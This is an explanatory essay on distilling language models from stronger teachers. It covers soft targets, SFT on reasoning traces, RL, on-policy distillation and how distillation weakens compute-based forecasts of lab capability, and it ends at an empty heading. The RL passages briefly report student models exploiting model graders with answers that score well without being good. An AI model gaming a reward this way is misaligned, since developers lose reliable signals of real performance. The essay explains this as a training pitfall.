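# Distillation from stronger AI models, and why a lab's own compute then says less about what its models can do

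## What is distillation, and why is compute used to predict what a model can do?

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. Engineers at Google named the method in 2015, when they used it to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones that cost less to run. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use it routinely. It has also become a matter of dispute between American AI companies and their Chinese competitors. Distillation complicates a common way of forecasting AI progress, which is to estimate what a company's models will be able to do from how much computing the company can afford.

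The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. On some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), R1 came close to o1, which the American company OpenAI had released the month before. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train R1, and OpenAI perhaps 4 × 10^25 to train o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages of training. The gap in company spending is similar. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months, with a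 range of four to 14 months.

The pattern came up again in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks models, gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). She gave no compute figure, so K3 is weaker evidence of a tenfold gap than R1 is.

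Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Even allowing for that, a model built with a tenth of the compute should be clearly worse if compute determines capability. Distillation is one explanation for why the difference is so small.

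### Two meanings of the word

In its original, narrower sense, distillation meant transferring what a large model, or a group of models whose predictions are averaged, had learned into a small model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it because these "cumbersome" models performed well but needed too much computation to run for millions of users.

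Their method relies on a classifier giving a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A good model shown a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". An ordinary training label (a hard target) contains only the word "BMW", while the teacher's full list of probabilities (a soft target) also shows that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. A student trained to match the list learns these similarities too.

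A confident teacher poses a difficulty, because its probabilities for wrong answers are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting called temperature. The model first produces a raw score z for each answer, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities q:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the normal temperature, T = 1, raw scores of 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot" become 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5, the same scores become roughly 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can learn from the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The engineers trained the student to match the teacher's softened list at the same high temperature, then ran the finished student at T = 1. They also trained it on the correct labels, with a lower weight, because a small model cannot copy the teacher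 exactly and they found that it helps if the student's errors are in the direction of the correct answer.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The engineers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network gave that digit on images of other digits. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected a setting that made it predict "3" too rarely, though they tuned this correction on the test images. In a speech-recognition test, they averaged the predictions of ten models and distilled the result into a single model of the same size as each of the ten. This model kept more than 80% of the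 accuracy gained by averaging.

A language model resembles such a classifier. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then picks one. To distil it in the 2015 sense, a developer needs the whole list of probabilities at every step. Most outsiders reach the strongest models through an API, the paid interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. The API returns the text the model produced, which is in effect a long string of hard targets. Lambert therefore holds that the technical form of distillation is impossible through APIs. It is possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because whoever runs the model can read the probabilities.

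People now usually use "distillation" for a simpler procedure, which is to send a stronger model a large number of requests, collect the answers, and train another model to predict that text. Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data, and Epoch AI calls this use of the word an abuse of terminology, but it now commonly covers any training on a stronger model's outputs. The text doesn't include the probabilities the teacher gave to other answers, but it can contain much more information than the labels used in 2015. A label for a photograph is one word, whereas a language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens and contain a complete worked solution.

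### Training stages and training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total is spread across several stages of training.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, developers train a model to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. This teaches it language and a wide range of knowledge. Around the time the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, co-written with people from Google DeepMind. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes later, developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL),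 the model attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely, such as giving a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Heavy use of RL produced reasoning models, the first of which was o1. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a step-by-step text called a reasoning trace, which may include false starts and corrections. These traces are valuable for training other models because they include the intermediate steps that a short final answer leaves out. Many providers hide them from customers.

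A lab's own compute includes everything the lab itself uses for training and experiments, not just the training compute of one model. Final training runs make up a small fraction of research compute at the companies for which Epoch AI has data. The median estimate for MiniMax in 2025, excluding its video models, is about 12%, which is close to OpenAI's share. Comparing the training compute of two finished models, such as R1 and o1, therefore leaves out most of the compute either lab used to work out how to build them.

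### Why forecasters use compute

To relate compute to capability, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that works for both weak and strong models. A single benchmark doesn't, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new models score near 100% on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assumes that each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, more when its capability is higher and less when it is lower. The method then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This allows two models to be compared even if nobody has run them on the same benchmark.

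The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026, many of them Chinese, an average of 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. A single score doesn't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted.

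The same researchers used their scale to study how capability depends on training compute. They took three generations of Llama, Meta's series of models, with four models in each. Within a generation, Meta had used the same data and algorithms and varied the training compute. Capability rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so going from one unit to ten raised it about as much as going from ten to a hundred. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and the same data and algorithms should thus have models that are less capable by about the same amount, however much compute the two are using.

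The size of that step is uncertain. The estimate comes from twelve models from one company, and multiplying compute by a given factor raised capability only about 60% as much in the Llama 3.1 generation as in Llama 2. The prediction also depends on the training recipes being equal, and recipes improve quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On the central estimate, a lab that trains a model a year after its rival could match it with a sixth of the compute.

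RL has further weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the score rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, and on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark it rose from 50% to 95%. Some of that gain came from letting the model write for longer before it answers. In the essay's judgement, using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

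Forecasters still use compute despite all this because a developer has to allocate it before training begins, others can check it afterwards, and the figure means the same thing at every company. Spending is another way to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Outsiders can make a fair estimate of spending on that scale, but they can hardly observe a lab's unpublished algorithms.

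### Whose teacher, and whose compute

In the February 2026 post to which Lambert was replying, Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Meta distilled the mid-sized and small models of its Llama 4 series from a much larger one called Behemoth. A student can also match or outperform its teacher. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) reports this for a student with the same capacity as its teacher, and Lambert gives Claude Sonnet as an example. He attributes much of Sonnet's time as Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

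Distillation is controversial when a lab learns from a competitor's model. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of doing so on a large scale. Labs outside China also learn from other companies' models. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, released the day before K3.

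For forecasting, distillation matters if it helps a lab with little compute more than a lab with a lot, whether or not the teacher's owner consented. If a method helps both equally, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its lead. Epoch AI applies this test to the ways a poorer lab might keep up. Richer labs also employ excellent researchers and have more compute to test their ideas, and they can copy what poorer labs publish. Training on a rival's outputs is the most one-sided method because it mostly helps whichever lab is behind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it saves several times the compute, but less than ten times, so other factors may also help poorer labs keep up. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results, according to The Decoder.

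A distilled model depends on the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the student's training material. According to Epoch AI, policies that set compute thresholds typically count only the student's training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) agrees with the European Commission's draft guidelines that developers should count the teacher's compute as well. Ho and colleagues instead excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress, because compute from outside the final training run might distort the relationship they were trying to measure. In doing so, they assumed that a student's capability depends partly on compute that someone else used, which a forecaster has to test.

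## At which stages of training can a stronger model teach a weaker one?

A lab can use a stronger model as a teacher at every stage of training. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher writes text and the student learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student learns from its own attempts at a task, but a teacher can write the tasks, score the attempts or correct them token by token. Researchers disagree about how much another company's model can help a lab with RL. The answer matters for forecasting because labs now get much of their models' ability from RL, which takes a lot of compute.

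### Pretraining and mid-training

A teacher can write or improve some of the text that the student learns to predict in pretraining. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly harmless work of this sort, in which a model cleans up existing data and uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

Machine-written text also enters pretraining by accident. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, the model it later turned into R1, on web pages and e-books. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added no synthetic data on purpose, but some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have gained knowledge from stronger models. For its 2026 model V4, DeepSeek filtered out auto-generated web pages, because training on too much of this text can make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse.

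Many developers follow the main part of pretraining with a phase they call mid-training. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now includes much more code, mathematics and worked solutions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek added agentic data at this stage to improve the model's coding. These data are records of a model carrying out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A lab can generate them with its own models or with a rival's.

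A teacher can supply only a small part of the text a large model needs. DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, the open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be very reasonable. Even 200 billion tokens would be about 0.6% of V4's pretraining text. A lab that relies heavily on distillation still has to pretrain a large model itself or start from someone else's open-weight model.

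### From a prompt to a training example

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is a key step in SFT and mid-training, which he treats here as one stage. An SFT dataset for a reasoning model typically has around a million prompts, each with a high-quality answer. A lab could produce one of these examples from a math problem like one in DeepSeek's R1 paper, where the task is to find the sum of the real solutions of an equation with a parameter a > 1.

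$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

The lab first needs the problem and a correct answer to check against. Here the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which equals 1 when a = 3. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

The lab then sends the problem to the teacher several times, say eight, and collects a reasoning trace and a final answer each time. The problem is easy to get wrong. Squaring both sides twice removes the square roots and gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, which has four real solutions that add up to 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four satisfies the original equation. With a = 3, the four are 1, −2, about 2.3 and about −1.3, and only 1 works. Some of the teacher's attempts may fail to discard the false solutions and give 0.

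The lab then filters the attempts with a short program that discards any whose final answer doesn't match the correct one, a method called rejection sampling. It can also remove attempts that are repetitive or switch between languages. DeepSeek used rejection sampling on its own model's outputs when it built R1. It mixed the best reasoning attempts with other material to make an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

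Finally, the lab joins the problem, a surviving trace and the final answer into one text. The student receives the problem and learns to predict the rest, one token at a time. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

$$L=-\sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the problem, y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and π_S is the probability the student gives that token given everything before it. A token to which the student gave a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability.

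SFT is closely related to the original form of distillation. The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

$$\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

Someone who has only the teacher's text can't calculate the sum, but can estimate it from the token the teacher picked, as log π_T(y_t) − log π_S(y_t). Training the student doesn't affect the first term, so removing it leaves the SFT loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) uses this derivation to describe SFT on a teacher's text as a sampled form of distillation. Each trace shows one draw from the teacher's probabilities at each step, and a large collection gradually reveals the probabilities themselves.

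The filter checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right formula through faulty algebra will pass. An essay or legal advice has no answer for a program to check, so the lab needs people or another model to judge it.

### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

If the lab had only the teacher's final answers, the training example would be the problem followed by (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The student could learn to produce that formula when it sees that equation, but the example doesn't show how to find it or why 0 is wrong. The student would also have to learn to get from the problem to the formula without writing any intermediate steps.

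A reasoning trace contains the method a model used to work on a problem. In the attempt DeepSeek printed, the model squares the equation, expands it into a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait" and returns to the original. A student model can use the same habits of stopping, checking and trying another route on thousands of other problems. A trace also provides far more training material than the answer alone, since it may have several thousand tokens and the answer only a dozen.

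Reasoning traces from models can be better for this purpose than solutions written by people. DeepSeek's researchers observed that people's solutions often leave out reflection and verification, which a model needs to practise. Lambert goes further, saying that data borrowed from another model would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. Providers therefore have a reason to hide their models' traces.

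### Reinforcement learning

RL needs no example solutions. To train R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program then gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct, and compared it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the equation above are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

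RL therefore works only on problems that the model can already sometimes solve. According to the blog addxorrol (2026), which credits RL with most of the past year's advances in coding and mathematics, the model needs a small but nontrivial chance of success. Developers call the lack of any initial success a cold start. SFT on a modest number of a teacher's traces can solve this problem by raising the student's success rate from zero to a few percent, after which RL can raise it further.

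A teacher can also help create the tasks. A software engineering task needs a copy of a codebase, tools for changing it and tests that check whether the change worked. Developers call this an environment, and a strong model can write much of the code for one. The student then learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating the teacher's answers.

A teacher can also score the student's answers. A program can check a number or run a test, but it can't assess whether a summary is good, so a developer can ask a strong model to grade the answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. DeepSeek's researchers avoided model graders for R1's reasoning tasks because students learn to exploit them with answers that score well without being good. They accepted that risk for general helpfulness. They had their own model V3 judge pairs of answers, four times per pair in random order, and kept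 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They then trained a separate grader on these pairs and used it in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because longer use led to exploitation.

While training V4, DeepSeek had the model grade its own outputs against rubrics, and used RL to train it to grade well. The company says this gave good results with only a small amount of human annotation. A lab that can do this has less need for a rival's model as a grader.

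### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines parts of SFT and RL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) defines it as distillation in which the student writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, which includes the SFT route above, the teacher writes it.

The student first attempts a problem. The teacher then processes the attempt without writing anything, and at each position calculates the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. In one common version, the student's training uses the difference between the two models at each token:

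$$A_t=\log \pi_T(y_t)-\log \pi_S(y_t)$$

Suppose the student has reached the fourth-degree equation and writes the first token of a claim that the solutions add up to 0. If the student gave this token a 60% chance and the teacher would have given it 2%, the difference in log probability is −3.4, and training makes the token less likely. If the student instead writes "check", which it gave a 5% chance and the teacher would have given 50%, the difference is +2.3, and training makes the token more likely. This method gives a correction at every token, while RL gives one score to the whole answer.

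The method also addresses a weakness of SFT. A student trained only on a teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make. Training on the student's own attempts gives it that practice, because those attempts include such mistakes.

Labs mainly use the method to combine specialist models. RL on one subject can damage a model's ability in another, so some labs train a separate copy of the model for each subject and merge the copies afterwards. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi does this. The engineers first use SFT to train one model on all subjects. They then make several copies and train each with RL on one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, they take the SFT model as the student, send each of its attempts to the specialist for that subject, and train the student on the specialist's corrections.

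They tested the approach on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a scale on which the SFT model scores 0 and the specialists score 1. The student trained by on-policy distillation reached 0.94. A single model trained with RL on all subjects together reached 0.88, and one trained with SFT on the specialists' written answers reached 0.82. The gap between SFT and on-policy distillation was widest in software engineering, where they transferred 65% and about 95% of the specialist's gain, respectively.

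For V4, DeepSeek used this method to replace the entire stage of RL on mixed subjects, with more than ten specialists it had trained itself as teachers. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 have also adopted it. *Open-MOPD* (2026) reports that the method passes on some subjects much better than others even when every problem goes to the correct specialist, partly because subjects with longer answers have more influence on training.

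On-policy distillation also seems to pass on skills better than facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four models on two kinds of synthetic task. When the teacher had a new skill, the students' accuracy rose from near zero to above 95%. When the teacher had new facts, the students' accuracy never rose above about 30%, because they kept spreading their guesses over answers they couldn't tell apart. These experiments are artificial, but DeepSeek's two V4 models also suggest that factual knowledge depends heavily on the size of the pretrained model. DeepSeek pretrained both on a similar amount of text. Before any later training, the larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 55% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA Verified test, and the smaller, with 284 billion, answered 30%.

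The method normally needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so a lab can usually apply it to a rival's model only if that model is open-weight. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) cites work on a "black-box" version, which may not need those probabilities.

### Does RL make borrowed data less important?

Lambert calls SFT on a teacher's traces "the start of a long, strenuous process". He says the lab must still generate and filter more data and then run extensive RL, which accounts for a larger share of the final performance than it used to. Most of the compute in RL goes into producing the student's attempts, and another model's text can't replace them. The lab also has to work through engineering problems that a teacher's traces don't solve, such as building varied environments whose rewards the student can't exploit.

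The main evidence for this view is R1-Zero, which shows that a lab can build a reasoning model without a stronger model's traces. DeepSeek took V3-Base, skipped SFT entirely and trained it with RL on mathematics, coding and logic problems, using simple rules to assign rewards. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to check and correct its own work without having been given examples of this.

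It doesn't show that traces are worth little. The V3-Base pretraining text already contained answers from OpenAI's models, along with a great deal of mathematical and programming material with worked reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers say this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. R1-Zero was also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, which is why DeepSeek built R1 by a longer route. It began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated RL with more SFT. The paper gives scores after each stage:

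| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | After first SFT | After first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

R1 finished only two points above R1-Zero on AIME, so the extra SFT hardly changed the final score after RL. But a few thousand SFT examples were enough to raise the model's score from about 16% to 59%, which is about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of RL. R1 got its reasoning ability from R1-Zero, a model from the same company, but the result suggests that good traces from any source can replace a lot of early RL.

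Small models gain even more. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek found small models did better after SFT on R1's traces than after the same RL that R1 had received. A student far below its teacher can therefore learn more from the teacher's text than from its own attempts. Lambert's argument is strongest for labs near the frontier, where there are fewer problems that only the teacher can solve. He makes an exception for subjects that are new to a lab. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A frontier model's answers would be very useful there for an initial SFT.

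Lambert was responding to Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who argues in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that RL has made distillation more valuable. Thompson says Chinese labs can use frontier models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch, which lets them improve quickly at much lower cost. He also says distillation doesn't explain all of their success. He doesn't explain how a frontier model would teach another model during RL, and some of the possible methods are much more plausible than others.

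Using a rival's model as a grader is the best documented of these methods. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of having Claude score answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model for RL. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges with Claude in DeepSeek's campaign, for grading and other purposes. R1-Zero's training involved 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million. Even if every exchange had graded one attempt, Claude would have covered less than 3% of a run that size. Lambert concludes that the effect was probably negligible. But a lab could get more out of a small number of grades by training its own grader on them. DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs for R1 took at least 264,000 judgements from V3, the same order of magnitude as Claude's 150,000 exchanges. Lambert thinks the exchanges may have been used to start an internal model of some kind.

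He also says that labs can't afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout RL. This is less clear. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, sending all of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens would cost roughly $130,000. Anthropic's Fable 5 may cost more, RL runs have grown since R1-Zero, and attempts at agentic tasks are much longer, but cost alone wouldn't stop a large lab. The better objection is that graders are unreliable, which fits DeepSeek's experience of models learning to exploit them.

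On-policy distillation would be the most direct way for a teacher to take part in RL, but in the published examples, Xiaomi and DeepSeek used specialist models they had trained with their own RL rather than rivals' models. In the Qwen3-30B experiment, the SFT answers for instruction-following came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and those for software engineering came from other open models, but all the teachers in the final stage were Xiaomi's own. This is close to the process Lambert describes, in which a lab starts training with data from other models and then relies mostly on its own RL.

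Thompson and Lambert are also partly answering different questions. Thompson quotes two investors, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who say that distillation can account for a small share of a Chinese model's total capability but a meaningful share of its advantage over American open models. Lambert is mostly talking about the share of total capability. If two labs have similar RL systems and only one can start from a frontier model's traces, the lab with the traces can enter a new subject sooner, even though most of its final performance comes from RL. The published evidence supports Lambert on where most of a model's ability comes from. Thompson's argument that a teacher saves time and money also holds up, mainly for the start of training in each subject and for tasks that a program can't grade.

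### Choosing a teacher, and overtaking it

The strongest model available is often not the best teacher. Lambert says that the two leading projects with fully open SFT data for reasoning, OpenThoughts and Olmo 3, have had a very hard time updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model no one expected to do well. He worked on Olmo 3, so he saw this firsthand, though he doesn't give scores for the teachers they tried. He has also written that outputs from certain teachers unexpectedly make a student worse.

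Ma and colleagues found that a stronger teacher can make a student worse. They repeated their experiment on Qwen3-30B but replaced their own mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same Alibaba family that was substantially better at mathematics. The student scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME competition before distillation, 65.3% after distillation from the specialist, and 51.6% after distillation from the larger model. In another version of the training method, which uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, the student's score fell to 0.4%.

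The researchers attribute the failure to differences in how the larger model and the student write. The larger model's probabilities began almost five times as far from the student's as the specialist's did. The larger model assigned low probabilities to many points in the student's usual way of writing a solution, even when the mathematics was fine, so most of the corrections discouraged what the student did without leading it to something better. The specialist had started as a copy of the student, so the two wrote in much the same way and differed mainly in what RL had taught the specialist.

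SFT works better than on-policy distillation when the teacher is much stronger than the student, but it does more harm to the student's other abilities. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), researchers used teachers with 8 billion parameters to train a model with 1.7 billion. On a set of agent tasks, SFT recovered 99% of the teachers' ability, compared with 73% for on-policy distillation. On tasks outside the training subjects, the SFT student lost 14.8 points, while the student trained by on-policy distillation lost 3.3.

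A teacher doesn't have to solve the training problems to help a student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers trained by the same recipe as the student with versions of those teachers that had received extra RL, using only problems that both teachers solved or both failed. Students improved with the RL-trained teacher even on problems it always got wrong, while the other teacher didn't help even on problems it always got right. The student therefore seems to learn something more general than correct answers, such as how to weigh possible next steps. That would help to explain why a teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it teaches. Lambert adds that open models may be easier to distil from than Claude or GPT because a lab can freely modify and experiment with them.

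A student model that only imitates one teacher usually performs worse than the teacher, especially if the student is smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while the distilled models' scores ranged from 72.6% for the largest to 28.9% for the smallest.

A student can outperform its teacher in a few ways, and the simplest is filtering. If a teacher solves a problem in two of eight attempts and the lab keeps only those two, the student trains only on correct solutions. Combining teachers also helps. When Xiaomi merged its specialist models into MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It trailed by 2.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark and by 0.8 on a software engineering benchmark. Overall, the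 student roughly matched its teachers, but it combined abilities that Xiaomi had trained into separate models.

The largest gains come from further RL. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction-following from their finished Qwen3-30B student. On a scale where the first specialists scored 1, the new ones scored 1.03, and distilling them into the student raised its score from 0.94 to 0.99. A lab can repeat this cycle without an outside teacher, but each round requires new RL on its own compute.

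## How much training compute does distillation save?

A teacher passes very little computation to its student directly, as an illustrative calculation shows. For each token it writes, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, and in many large models they are a small fraction of the total. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens of training text:

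$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{11} = 2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is 0.5% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1, and about 1/25,000 of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP it estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. The teacher's size is a guess, since American labs rarely publish the size of their best models. A teacher ten times as large would still use only 5% of R1's training compute to write the text.

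Training the student on the text also takes compute, about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a student as large as this teacher would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5% of R1's training compute.

The text a teacher model writes is valuable because of the compute used to train the teacher, which may be thousands of times the compute used to generate the text. The saving that matters for forecasting is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a lab without distillation would have to raise its training compute to reach the same capability. Outsiders can't measure this gain directly, because that would require a lab to train the same frontier model with and without a teacher. Most of the evidence comes from small models and rough comparisons between companies.

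### The volume and price of borrowed text

Labs have distilled models using far fewer than 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that these examples averaged around 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion in total. For two campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange with Claude. The table treats each set of tokens as if the 100-billion-parameter teacher in the calculation above had generated it.

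| Training set | Tokens | Compute to write it | Share of R1's training compute | Price at $25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's examples for smaller models | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.02% | $100,000 |
| Olmo 3's SFT dataset | 20 billion | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.1% | $500,000 |
| Two reported campaigns | 150–400 billion | 3–8 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.75–2% | $3.75–10 million |

The assumed price is five times the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol, because providers usually charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. A real bill would also include the prompts, which are long in agentic tasks, and the attempts that a lab throws away. Still, $10 million is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

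The size of a finished dataset understates how much compute the teacher used, because labs often generate many tokens to get a few good ones. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, along with credits for Microsoft's cloud, to make synthetic data. Any conversion to FLOP is rough, because Frontier's chips differ from the usual ones and generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At a tenth of the speed that Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) assume for training on Nvidia's H100 chip in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a million GPU-hours is about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of R1's training compute, so a few million could approach 10%.

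Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A large research cluster requires a large upfront financial commitment, while an API charges only for what a customer uses. This matters most to a lab that has money but can't get enough chips.

Distillation saves money and time as well as compute. A lab without a teacher model could pay experts to write its training examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from someone at the AI company Zyphra, suggests that Chinese labs prefer to distil from models because it is vastly cheaper than hiring people and gives much of the same quality. Zyphra does the same. A forecast that converts the whole advantage of distillation into compute would leave out these other savings.

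### What a "60,000 times" saving leaves out

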